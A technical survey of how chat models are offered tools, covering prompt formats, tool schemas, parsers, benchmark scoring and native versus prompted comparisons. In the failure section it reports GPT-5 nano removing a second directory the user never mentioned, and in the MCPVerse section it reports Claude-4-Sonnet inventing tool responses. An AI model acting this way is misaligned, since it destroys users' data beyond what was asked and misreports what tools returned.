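# Prompt formats for function calling: how instructions, tool schemas and output rules affect whether chat models use tools correctly

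## How a chat model is offered tools and asks to use one

Function calling, or tool calling, connects a chat model to other software. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look up the weather, query a database or send an email. It can, however, write a function call (or tool call), which is a line that names a function and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it prompts, watches for calls, checks them, runs the tools and returns the results.

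To use tools, a chat model needs text that describes which tools exist, how to request one and what to do when none of them suits the question. The prompt format is the wording and layout of that text. Part of the text usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

Researchers first got models to use tools by prompting alone. ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) prompts a model to combine written reasoning with actions. *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs* (Chen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this approach from training models to write the calls. Toolformer (Schick and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach and relies on self-supervision, meaning that the model helps to produce its own training examples. The commercial interface dates from 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023)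 announced gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The company had fine-tuned both models to detect when a question needs a function and to write JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data) that fits the function's signature. On the same day, the software developer Willison (2023) explained that the model returns JSON describing the function to call, and the developer's code executes it and passes the results back.

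### One request, from question to answer

One example in OpenAI's announcement paired a question about the weather in Boston with a function named `get_current_weather`. It has been a stock example ever since, and it is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The developer begins with a tool schema, a machine-readable description that gives the function's name, its purpose, and its parameters with their types. In OpenAI's version, the parameters are a location, which is a string of text, and a unit, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. The schema is the model's only source of information about the function, since the model is not given the code that fetches the weather.

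A chat template then converts the list of messages, their roles and the tool schemas into the single string of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model reads. Chen and colleagues print the string for the Boston question. It starts with a marker that opens a turn, the role name "tools", the schema in JSON and a closing marker. A system turn then tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the user's question follows. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A second version puts the schema inside the system turn instead, along with instructions for using it.

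In their illustration, the model outputs `[get_current_weather(location="Boston")]` followed by an end marker. When the question is where Boston is and no functions are offered, it outputs an ordinary sentence about Massachusetts. Both outputs are just text, and no program has contacted a weather service yet.

A parser then finds the function call in the output and turns it into data, here the function's name and one argument with its value. If the parser does not recognise the call, the harness may treat the line as a normal reply and show the user code instead of the weather.

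Once the harness has a readable call, it runs the function. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, states that the application executes the function. Safety checks also belong here, since the harness can refuse a call or ask a person before running it. The 2023 announcement advised asking users to confirm before an application sends an email, posts online or buys something.

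If the function returns a temperature of 15 degrees and rain, the harness adds this result, which may be JSON or plain text, to the conversation as a new message with an identifier that links it to the call. It then sends the tool definition, the question, the call and the result to the model again. The model either answers that it is 15 degrees and raining in Boston or writes another call, and the process repeats.

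### The parts of a tool prompt

In prompt-based calling, a developer sets all this up in ordinary prompt text and reads the call from the model's ordinary reply. This works with any chat model that follows instructions well enough. Here is a complete prompt for the Boston request. The lines in capitals are labels for the reader and are not part of the prompt.

```
ROLE INSTRUCTION
You help travellers plan their day. Use a tool whenever the
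answer depends on conditions right now.

TOOL LIST
There is one tool:
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Reports present conditions in one city. No forecasts.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Town and state, such as Denver, CO"
      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
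      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}

OUTPUT-FORMAT RULE
To use the tool, reply with one JSON object and no other text:
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "..."}}

IF NO TOOL FITS, OR AN ARGUMENT IS MISSING
If the tool cannot help, answer in plain words and do not write
a call. If you do not know which place is meant, ask.
```

The application puts the user's question after this text. A good reply would be `{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston, MA"}}`, which omits the unit because the schema does not require it.

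The role instruction sets the model's general tendency, which here is to use the tool for anything current. The tool list describes the function, partly in formal terms (the types and permitted units) and partly in plain English, and the model reads both as text. The output-format rule specifies the exact form of the call, because a parser written for one form will usually miss another. The final clause covers the two situations in which the model should make no call. Developers can easily leave this clause out, because they mostly test the prompt with questions that the tool can answer.

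Working prompts have much the same structure but are more insistent. *SkillBoost* (2026) prints the fourth version of a prompt for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert function calling agent. Its first rule, which it describes as the most important, requires every call to be in a JSON array inside a particular pair of tags, and warns that calls in any other form will not run. Other rules require exact function names and discourage needless calls by forbidding the model to call the same function twice in one turn, log in automatically, or list directories unless the user asks for it. It is doubtful that these prohibitions would suit an application outside the benchmark, since an assistant that manages files often has to look in a directory before it can act.

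A harness can do some of this work. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe a system that executes a function only when every parameter has a value. If one is missing, the system tries to get it in a further step, and if that fails, it abandons the task rather than make a partial call. This kind of check catches missing arguments but not invented ones, because a call with an invented value looks complete.

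### The same request through a native interface

In a native interface the developer declares the tools in a separate field, and the provider's software puts them into the format on which the provider trained the model. In OpenAI's current interface the Boston request looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "instructions": "You help travellers plan their day. ...",
  "input": "What is the weather like in Boston?",
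  "tools": [{
    "type": "function",
    "name": "get_current_weather",
    "description": "Reports present conditions in one city. ...",
    "parameters": { (the same as before) }
  }]
}
```

The reply contains an item of type `function_call`, with the function's name, its arguments as JSON and an identifier for the call.

The most visible difference is that the developer no longer writes an output-format rule or a parser. The role instruction stays, and the clause on declining should too, because OpenAI advises developers to say in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. The developer can also enforce some of this with a setting called `tool_choice`, which can leave the choice to the model, require at least one call, require one particular function, or forbid calls entirely.

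A native function call is still handled as text. OpenAI says it injects the function definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model has been trained on, and that they are billed as input tokens. In *OpenAI function calling*, a lesson from the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, removing the weather function from a short request reduces the prompt to 15 tokens. With native calling, the developer can't see the final string or change its layout.

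The same division exists with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the developer has to assemble more of it. The server that runs the model fills in the chat template and applies a parser, which has to match the model family's format. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) found no working parser for Velvet-14B, whose makers reportedly trained it for tool calling, so they tested it through prompt text. BFCL supports both routes and labels them FC (for function calling) and PROMPT. A BFCL score therefore applies to a model used through a particular route, and often only the suffix "-FC" on the model's name shows which.

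### How a call can fail

There are five basic ways for the Boston request to go wrong, and different parts of the prompt bear on each.

| Failure | In the Boston example | Part of the prompt most directly involved |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The model guesses at the weather, or apologises for having no live data | Role instruction; the tool's description |
| Needless call | The user asks where Boston is, and the model looks up its weather | Clause on declining |
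| Wrong tool | A forecast tool is also on offer, and the model calls that | Names and descriptions in the tool list |
| Wrong argument | The model leaves out the state, or invents a city | Parameter descriptions; clause on missing arguments |
| Unreadable format | The call is right, but a bracket is missing or a sentence surrounds it | Output-format rule, or the native interface |

The right-hand column shows what one would expect given what each part is for, but experiments do not always confirm it. The parts also interact. A strongly worded instruction to use tools may fix missing calls but cause unnecessary ones.

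Needless calls and wrong arguments often come together. The teacher in *OpenAI function calling* forces a call to the weather function on a message that has nothing to do with weather. The model has to fill in the location field, so it writes San Francisco, California, and does so again on a second run. The call is readable and a harness would run it, so this kind of failure is worse in practice than a missing bracket, which causes a visible error.

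When Sassella and colleagues asked 16 models to book a hotel room through a `book_hotel` function, FastwebMIIA-7B copied out the function's description instead of calling it, and Minerva-7B wrote a small Python program to book the room through a made-up web address. Both responses count as no call. In another item, the user asked to delete a directory named Drafts and everything in it. GPT-5 nano checked the directory's contents, issued the calls to remove the file and the directory, and then wrote another call to remove a second directory, ArchivedProjects, which the user had not mentioned.

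Researchers divide the failures in slightly different ways. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for attributing errors, separates missed tools, wrong arguments and calls that should not have happened, and splits the wrong arguments further into errors about time, missing arguments and incorrect values. A request that needs several tools counts as a success only if every tool and every argument is right. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) is more forgiving and gives separate marks for choosing the function, for naming the arguments and for filling them in. Its measure for the last of these is

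$$\text{AVC} = \frac{\text{correctly named arguments that also have the right value}}{\text{correctly named arguments}}$$

so that a call with one bad value out of five gets 0.8. On an all-or-nothing measure the same call gets zero. Two studies can thus report very different effects from the same change to a prompt, simply because one gives partial credit.

### How BFCL scores an answer

Most of the numbers in this field come from BFCL or something modelled on it. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, built it from expert-curated and user-contributed functions and prompts. The project's page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists its versions. Version 1 tested single calls, choices between several functions, and parallel calls. Version 2 added the user-contributed material, which the benchmark calls "live". Version 3 added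 multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format.

A typical item has a question, one or more schemas and a reference answer. One example in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified copy of the benchmark in a public collection of model tests, involves a loaded die that comes up six 60% of the time. The user wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model is offered the function `calc_binomial_probability`, and the expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The user never mentions n, k or p, so the model has to use the schema to match each number to a parameter.

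For single-turn items, BFCL compares syntax trees. A syntax tree is the structure a program produces when it parses a line of code. It contains the function's name and, beneath it, each argument with its value. The checker ignores spacing and argument order, and tests whether the function, the parameters, and their types and values are right. For some parameters, the reference answer lists acceptable values. *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules for its own judge, requires the function's name to match exactly, including capitalization, and ignores the order of parallel calls. For multi-turn conversations, Sassella and colleagues explain that BFCL checks both the state of a simulated system, such as a file system, and the model's responses after every turn, and fails the whole item if any check fails.

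In the hotel item, a call with the right meaning scored zero because of how the date was written. The user wants a single room for two nights at the Hilton in Chicago, starting from "10th December 2022". The reference answer accepts four ways of writing the date: 2022-12-10, 10/12/2022, Dec 10, 2022 and December 10, 2022. Qwen3-8B chose the right function, hotel, city, room type and number of nights, but it copied the user's wording for the date, which is not on the list. The smaller Qwen3-4B wrote 2022-12-10 and passed. Sassella and colleagues print only a simplified schema, so the full one may name a date format, in which case the larger model did miss an instruction. But the date it gave is unambiguous, and the partial-credit measure above would give the call 0.8.

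Punctuation can have the same effect. In an item about the area of a circle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote `[geometry.area_circle(radius=10)]` and passed, while Velvet-14B put quotation marks around the same call, inside the brackets, and failed. The quotation marks turn the call into text, so the checker finds a list with no call in it. A model can also fail by answering the question without calling the tool. GPT-5 nano, working through the native interface, solved a quadratic equation correctly, but BFCL marked it wrong because it had not used the solver provided.

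These errors are common. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with human judgement and found that BFCL v4's verdicts differed on 40 of 200 tasks. Disagreement rates for the other three ranged from 9.8% to 30.5%, and benchmarks that use a language model as judge also made mistakes. This makes it hard to compare prompts, because an instruction that happens to push a model towards the accepted date format will raise its score without making it better at booking hotels.

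BFCL also measures irrelevance detection, the share of cases with no suitable tool in which the model makes no call. Some papers, including that of Chen and colleagues, call this relevance detection. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, the model may either explain why no function applies or simply reply without a call. A separate group of items tests the opposite case, in which the model should make a relevant call, but the arguments need not be correct.

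Any response without a call passes the irrelevance check, so a model that cannot call tools at all will score very well on it. In the runs by Sassella and colleagues, Minerva-7B scored 0.0% on every group of BFCL items that needed a call and 99.9% on the group that rewards abstaining. They averaged the four groups with equal weight, which gave it 25.0% overall. FastwebMIIA-7B scored 8.7% and 13.2% on the two single-turn groups, but its overall score was lower, at 24.5%.

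## The formats of the model families, and benchmark runs with and without them

The format behind a native interface differs between model families, and sometimes between two models from one company. Makers of open-weight models publish their formats because users need them to run the models properly, while makers of closed models publish only fragments. Researchers have run some models on the same tasks both through the native interface and with the tools described in the prompt. In one such test, a Claude model lost three quarters of its score without its own format. Other models' scores hardly changed, and a few improved.

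### The published formats

OpenAI trained its open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, on a format called harmony. The example that OpenAI publishes with it starts with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort. The message also names three channels for the model's output: analysis (its reasoning), commentary (tool calls and remarks about them) and final (the answer to the user). One line says that function calls must go to the commentary channel. The tool list comes in a separate developer message, below the developer's own instructions, and describes each function in the style of TypeScript, a programming language. The weather tool becomes:

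```
// Reports present conditions in one city. No forecasts.
type get_current_weather = (_: {
// Town and state, such as Denver, CO
location: string,
unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;
```

Descriptions become comments, and the question mark after `unit` marks that parameter as optional. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. Most developers never write harmony themselves because hosting services and the common server programs do it for them.

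For Claude, the developer sends each tool as a JSON schema, and the API builds a system prompt around the schemas. Anthropic's *Define tools* outlines that prompt. The prompt opens with a statement that the model has a set of tools for answering the user's question, followed by formatting instructions, a note on writing parameter values, the schemas, the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration. Anthropic prints only a placeholder for the formatting instructions, so outsiders do not know exactly how Claude marks a call. According to the note on parameter values, software reads the output with regular expressions (search patterns) and does not expect valid XML, which suggests that Claude uses tags of some kind.

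Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, from the time of Claude 3, describes Claude's older format, in which developers wrote the tools into the prompt by hand. Claude then produced a tagged block with the function's name and parameters, and the developer's code ran the function and returned the result in another tagged block. Anthropic recommended no more than three to five tools with this format. It said the format that replaced it was more reliable, especially for complex tasks, but gave no figures.

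OpenAI does not publish the syntax of its closed models. Harmony imitates the structure of OpenAI's current API, so the unpublished syntax may resemble Harmony, but OpenAI does not say that it does.

Alibaba's Qwen3 uses a format called ChatML. The blog post *ChatML vs Harmony* describes ChatML as the classic approach, with XML-style tags around both the tool definitions and the calls. The definitions are JSON schemas in the system turn.

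Google has changed its format twice in a short time. Gemma 3 uses ordinary prompt text for function calling, with at least two conventions. *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example*, by the developer Schmid, lists functions in the prompt as Python signatures, and the model writes a Python call in a code block labelled `tool_code`. The result is returned in the user's turn in a `tool_output` block. Google's own guide, which circulates in a Chinese copy titled *使用 Gemma 进行 Function Calling(函数调用)*, uses JSON for both the definitions and the call, and forbids any other text in a reply that contains a call. The model's reply in Schmid's example would break that rule, because it begins with a sentence explaining that it needs to convert a currency.

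FunctionGemma is a version of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, that Google trained specifically for function calling. Ollama, which distributes it, notes that it keeps Gemma 3's architecture but uses a different chat format. The tool list goes in a developer turn, after the sentence "You are a model that can do function calling with the following functions". Unsloth's *FunctionGemma*, a guide from a company that makes fine-tuning software, says the model requires this sentence, and Unsloth's copy of the model inserts it if the developer leaves it out. The tool definitions use a compact notation with a special token, a vocabulary entry that the model's maker reserves for marking structure, on either side of every string. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that the special tokens changed again with Gemma 4. Google's function-calling guide for Gemma 4 puts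 the definitions in the system turn, directly after the developer's text, in a notation much like FunctionGemma's.

| Family | Where the tool list goes | How schemas are written | What marks a call | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Developer message, below the developer's instructions | TypeScript-style types | The function's name in the message header, and a special token at the end | Function calls must go to the commentary channel |
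| OpenAI's closed models | System message | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Claude | System prompt, above the developer's own text | JSON Schema | Not published; the API returns a `tool_use` block | Partly published: the model has tools, and how to write values |
| Qwen3 | System turn, inside tags | JSON Schema | XML-style tags | A short text introducing the tools |
| Gemma 3 | Ordinary prompt text | Python signatures or JSON | A `tool_code` block or a bare JSON object | In Google's version, the form of the call and a ban on other text |
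| FunctionGemma | Developer turn | A compact notation of its own | Special tokens at the start and end | One required sentence |

The published instructions mostly explain how to format a call. They give little guidance on when to make one and none on what to do if no tool fits, so developers have to write that instruction themselves.

Here is the call for the weather in Boston in three of these formats. The words in capitals stand for special tokens.

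```
gpt-oss
CHANNEL commentary to=functions.get_current_weather
CONSTRAINT json MESSAGE {"location": "Boston, MA"} END-OF-CALL

FunctionGemma
START-OF-CALL call:get_current_weather{location:ESCAPE Boston, MA ESCAPE}
END-OF-CALL

Claude, as the API returns it
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_...",
 "name": "get_current_weather", "input": {"location": "Boston, MA"}}
```

All three calls carry the same function name and argument. In gpt-oss's format, the name is outside the JSON, so a parser that expects a JSON object containing the name would find only the arguments. FunctionGemma's call contains no JSON at all. For Claude, the API has already parsed the model's output.

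### Parsers and adapters

Server software for open-weight models therefore needs a separate parser for nearly every family. vLLM, a widely used server, has a parser just for FunctionGemma that looks for the two special tokens and reads the name and arguments between them. When Sassella and colleagues ran their 16 models on BFCL, they used vLLM's `hermes` parser for Qwen3, `mistral` for Ministral and `openai` for gpt-oss. Llama-3.1-8B needed a parser for JSON calls, and they list two parsers for Llama-3.2-3B, one for JSON and one for Python-style calls.

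Some of these parsers did not work. The parser chosen for Gemma 3 could not read the model's output properly, so the published Gemma scores come from prompt-based calling. A known fault in the handling of the harmony format affected gpt-oss-20b whenever a task needed several calls at once. The model scored zero in every such category and averaged only 33.8% on the expert-written single-turn items. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that the model is weak, although the format's developers had an open bug report about the fault.

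FunctionGemma has a similar problem with BFCL itself, which does not support the model's special tokens. On Google's developer forum, Filip_Fan asked how to reproduce the model's published scores, in *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*. The reply confirmed that this takes a custom adapter, a small piece of code that writes prompts and reads calls in FunctionGemma's format. The published results, such as about 61.6% on BFCL's simplest category, came from a prompt template that follows the format strictly. No official version of BFCL with such an adapter was public, so anyone who wants to check the scores has to write one, and a mistake in it would lower the result without any sign of the cause.

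Google's answer to another user, vncntrsnlt, in *Best way to finetune for structured final output instead of plain text*, suggests that FunctionGemma would work badly if a developer tried to avoid this by giving it tools in a more common notation. The model has no separate component for reading tool definitions. It learned to call tools through training, and that ability depends on the exact format of the definitions. FunctionGemma is an extreme case because it is tiny and specialised, and Google's *FunctionGemma* presents it as a base for further training. On a test of phone commands, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 58% to 85%. Larger chat models have been trained on far more kinds of text and can follow a format that is new to them from the prompt alone, though only experiments can show how much worse they perform with it.

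### Ten models on real tools

*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same 250 tasks, with and without their families' tool-calling formats. The tools come from 65 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from 2024 for connecting models to software. The tasks involve data such as maps, flight schedules and files, and people checked that a model could not solve them without tools. Scores depend on the final outcome. A language model compares written answers with the reference, and scripts check changes to files.

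For the prompt-based runs, Lei and colleagues put the tool schemas in the system prompt and asked for calls as a JSON list. They needed this method because some APIs limit the number of tools. The limit for GPT-4o and GPT-5 is 128. In the small setting, each task came with only the servers it required. In the large setting, every task came with 32 servers, which together have more than 220 tools and take up about 44,000 tokens. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three difficulty levels.

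| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, prompted | Many tools, native | Many tools, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
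| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 42.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.4 | 60.6 | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0 | 52.7 | – | – |

Claude-4-Sonnet was an outlier, losing 27 points with few tools and 47 with many. Lei and colleagues put its hallucination rate above 70%, and report that it often made up the tools' responses despite an instruction in the prompt not to. They blame the mismatch between their template and the ones in Claude's training.

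Two details in the documents make that explanation more specific. First, for the legacy format, Anthropic told developers to stop Claude's output at the tag that closes a call, so that it would not keep writing before the real result arrived. The prompt that Lei and colleagues print asks for a bare JSON list, which has no closing tag to stop at. It also shows the model the tags in which results will come back, so a model that keeps writing could fill them in itself. Second, Anthropic says Claude often comments on what it is doing before it calls a tool, but this prompt forbids any text beside the list. Neither detail proves the cause, but a developer could change either one and test the effect. The size of the drop may not carry over to models later than Claude-4-Sonnet, which dates from 2025.

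For the other nine models, the interface made little difference with few tools. Six scored higher when prompted and three scored lower, all by less than five points. With 250 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. All three Qwen3 models scored higher when prompted. The prompt lists the schemas inside a pair of tags, as Qwen3's own template does, so it may resemble their training data more than Claude's.

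That resemblance did not help the larger Qwen3 models once the tool list grew. With the longer list, Qwen3-235B-2507 gained 8 points when it received the tools natively but lost 12 when it received them in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus lost 5 points natively and 14 in the prompt. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, lost about 8 points either way, and it scored slightly higher with the tools in the prompt at both list lengths. It was also the weakest model in the test, so its score had less room to fall.

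GPT-5, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2 have no native score for the long list because of API limits. They scored 23.4, 31.4 and 16.3 with the tools in the prompt, and GPT-5 fell from first place to near the bottom of the ranking. GPT-5 had done equally well in both modes with few tools, so prompt-based calling alone can't explain the fall. When a search step picked five servers for each task, GPT-5 scored 45.0. A developer who hits a tool limit would probably do better to shorten the list than to move all of it into the prompt.

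### Smaller models and older GPTs on BFCL

Results on BFCL are different, partly because its rules are different. Sassella and colleagues tried native and prompt-based calling on every model that supported both, and report that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B did better across the board with prompt-based calling. This surprised them because it meant giving up the structured calls Meta had trained the models on. They print only the better result for each Llama, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It is also unclear whether the models wrote worse calls in native mode or the parsers misread good ones.

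GPT-5 nano is the one model for which they print both sets of scores, in per cent.

| BFCL group | Native | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, expert-written | 65.4 | 76.7 |
| Single-turn, user-contributed | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Multi-turn | 37.0 | 0.8 |
| No suitable tool | 88.5 | 45.4 |
| Overall | 64.4 | 46.6 |

Sassella and colleagues write that prompting was clearly better than native function calling on both single-turn groups, but the figures support this only for the expert-written items. They attribute the lower scores of native function calling to simple math problems, like the quadratic equation, that the model solved correctly without calling the available tool.

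The row for items with no suitable tool fits this explanation. When prompted, GPT-5 nano made a call in more than half of the cases where it should have made none. It seems to have become more likely to call tools in general, which raises its score on BFCL items that require a call and lowers it on items where the correct response is to make none. The wording of the prompt could well have this effect, since Lei and colleagues modelled it on BFCL's approach and told the model in it that it would need to make one or more calls. In an application, a user with a quadratic equation would be happy with a correct answer from either mode and would care more about the needless calls.

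The multi-turn result is harder to interpret. A fall from 37.0% to 0.8% is too large to come from a tendency to call tools. All the other models that Sassella and colleagues list as prompted also did badly on multi-turn items, and the best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 7.4%. Qwen3, gpt-oss-20b and Ministral, all tested natively, scored between 15% and 31%. The prompted group contains many weaker models, which accounts for part of the gap. But GPT-5 nano is not weak, so its result suggests that BFCL's prompt mode, or the software used to run it, may handle long conversations badly.

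*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) points out that BFCL's official multi-turn score also counts a clarifying question as a failed turn, and so penalises a model that asks permission before deleting something. When a scripted user answered such questions, 29 of 101 conversations passed, compared with 11 of the same 101 under the standard rules. Anthropic recommends its larger models for ambiguous queries because they ask for clarification when they need it. If a native interface encourages such questions and a prompt that demands function calls suppresses them, BFCL's scoring will favour the prompt.

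In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and four sizes of Qwen3 on single-turn calls. On the expert-written items, Phi-4 Mini scored 9.5% with its native format and 41.9% with the prompt. On the user-contributed items, it scored 30.0% and 62.5%. Most Qwen3 scores changed by less than three points, usually in favour of the prompt, but Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 83.0% to 65.3% on the expert-written items when prompted. Taheri and colleagues conclude that models call functions more accurately when the task looks like ordinary instruction-following. Their figures support this strongly for Phi-4 Mini but hardly at all for Qwen3. Phi-4 Mini's native score of 9.5% is so low that a faulty template or parser seems as likely a cause as the model itself.

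Sassella and colleagues reported native scores for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, which by their own rule means that native calling was better overall. Their overall score includes multi-turn conversations and items with no suitable tool, the groups in which GPT-5 nano's scores fell most when it was prompted. Taheri and colleagues left both groups out, which may explain why their Qwen3 results seem to conflict with these. A team that tests only single-turn calls may therefore recommend prompting for a model that would do better natively in a longer conversation.

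*Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) reports a similar comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on version 2 of BFCL. GPT-4o scored 73.8 with native function calling and 79.4 with prompting, and GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5 and 79.0. When the instructions also asked the models to reason step by step, the gap shrank from more than five points to about two. Part of the native disadvantage may therefore come from writing the call without reasoning first. On Lei and colleagues' tasks, which are scored only on the outcome, GPT-4o did equally well in both modes when there were few tools.

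### What changes along with the interface

A test that runs a model in two modes changes several things at once, most obviously the wording of the prompt. The prompt by Lei and colleagues contains nine tips, including advice to try other methods if one fails and an assurance that the answer exists. The program they print for the main test passes the model only the conversation and the tools. If the native runs lacked these tips, the small gains with prompting could come from the tips, and the losses would understate the harm done by the format.

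The result also depends on which prompt is used for prompt-based calling. Taheri and colleagues compared a standard prompt with their own method. Their method also describes the tools in ordinary text, but it treats them as part of the model's system instructions and has a separate small model make the calls. On the expert-written items, Phi-4 Mini scored 41.9% with the standard prompt and 77.4% with their method. On the user-contributed items, it did better with the standard prompt, scoring 62.5% compared with 44.3%. The two kinds of prompting differ by about as much as prompting and native calling do, so we can learn little about prompting in general from testing a single prompt.

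The same caution applies to their most striking claim. Using their method, Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% on BFCL's simplest expert-written category, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 scored about 73% with native function calling. But those two models scored 95.5% and 88.0% on the next category, which should be harder because it adds a choice between several functions. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern with a standard prompt, scoring 77.3% and 95.0%. Something about the simple items, or the way the standard runs handle them, seems to lower scores in both native and prompted modes. The simple category also includes Java and JavaScript functions, which may explain the lower scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a small prompted model calls functions better than the large ones.

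Native and prompted runs also differ in the software around the model. A native run uses the provider's parser, and a prompted run uses one that the researchers wrote or borrowed. In the program that Lei and colleagues print, the task ends at the first reply without a recognised call, so the model can fail the whole task because the parser missed one call. A native interface may also control the output directly. When a developer forces Claude to use a tool, the API writes the beginning of the reply, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema. In multi-turn tasks, the two setups may also format earlier calls and results differently.

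With an open-weight model, researchers could separate most of these causes by building the exact native string by hand and changing one part at a time. For example, they could move the tool list, rewrite the schemas or replace the markers around the call, while keeping the instructions the same and checking the parser by eye. They cannot do this with Claude or OpenAI's closed models, because the exact strings are secret.

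## Experiments on the form of the call: JSON, plain language and code

Most native interfaces pass a call's arguments as JSON, and most prompt-based ones do the same. JSON is easy to parse, but chat models are trained on far more prose and program code than JSON function calls. Some researchers have therefore let models choose tools in plain language, and others have let them write Python scripts. Both groups report gains, some of them large. Part of these gains came from other changes made along with the new format, and the gain from plain language was smaller when a second team repeated the test.

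### Natural Language Tools

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) describes a method (NLT) in which the model lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it, instead of writing a function call. Before making the list, the model reads the user's message and writes down a thought. A parser then finds the tools marked YES and runs them. A later step, often a second model, writes the reply.

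The prompt has five parts: the model's role, the purpose of the search, the tool list, a description of the output and an example of it. Here is a shortened prompt with that layout for one of the two test settings, customer service for a music venue.

```
ROLE
You assist Alex, who answers customers of a music venue.

PURPOSE
Decide which topics below the customer raises, or which are relevant.

TOOL LIST
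Website information (buying tickets, tracking orders, policies)
Past purchases (earlier orders, receipts, returns)
Talk to a human (the customer asks for a live agent)

OUTPUT DESCRIPTION
Think first. Then write every topic, each with YES or NO.

OUTPUT EXAMPLE
Thinking: ...
Website information -- YES/NO
Past purchases -- YES/NO
Talk to a human -- YES/NO
Assessment finished.
```

If a customer writes that a T-shirt has not arrived after two weeks, the right output has YES beside past purchases and NO beside the rest.

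Johnson and colleagues compared this with each model's native interface in a 2×2×2 design that varied the interface, the setting and the wording of the prompt. The settings were the music venue, with seven tools, and a mental health service, with eight. GPT-5 nano wrote the second wording by paraphrasing the first. Each of the ten models answered each setting's 16 invented messages five times in every condition, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in total. None of the tools took parameters. A trial passed only if the model chose exactly the expected set of tools.

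Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with the native interfaces to 87.5% with NLT, and all ten models improved. The five closed models rose from 79.6% to 90.2% and the five open-weight models from 58.7% to 84.8%. Two open-weight models raised the average considerably. Kimi K2 gained 50 points and Llama 4 Scout gained 33, while the other eight models gained about 12.5 on average. The average gain across all ten models was 15.4 points with the paraphrased prompts and 21.2 with the original wording.

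The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because five answers to the same message mostly show how consistent a model is. The effective sample is 32 messages, each accounting for about 3 points of a model's score. GPT-5 gained 6.25 points, the same as if it had gone from always wrong to always right on two messages.

### What else differed between the two prompts

Johnson and colleagues offer five explanations for the gain. The model no longer has to produce strict syntax, it chooses tools without also having to write the reply, it works in a kind of text its training covered well, it has to consider every tool, and its prompt is shorter. They print all their prompts, so readers can check which of these changed.

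Both the NLT and native prompts made tool selection a separate step. The native prompt made the model an assistant whose only job was to call the right checking functions, and did not ask it to write to the customer. Both prompts also asked the model to think before choosing tools, though models may not have obeyed this equally in both formats, since one trained on native calls might go straight to the call. A developer who replaces an ordinary assistant with NLT would change both the selection step and the request to think at once, and would also add a step to every reply, including those that need no tool.

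Requiring a verdict on each tool is a real difference from the native interface, where a model can pass over a tool without showing that it considered it. Of the 32 messages, 14 required two or more tools, and Johnson and colleagues found that such messages failed more often with native calls. A checklist would probably help with these messages whatever syntax it used. Its drawback is that it grows with the catalogue, so a model with a hundred tools must write a hundred verdicts.

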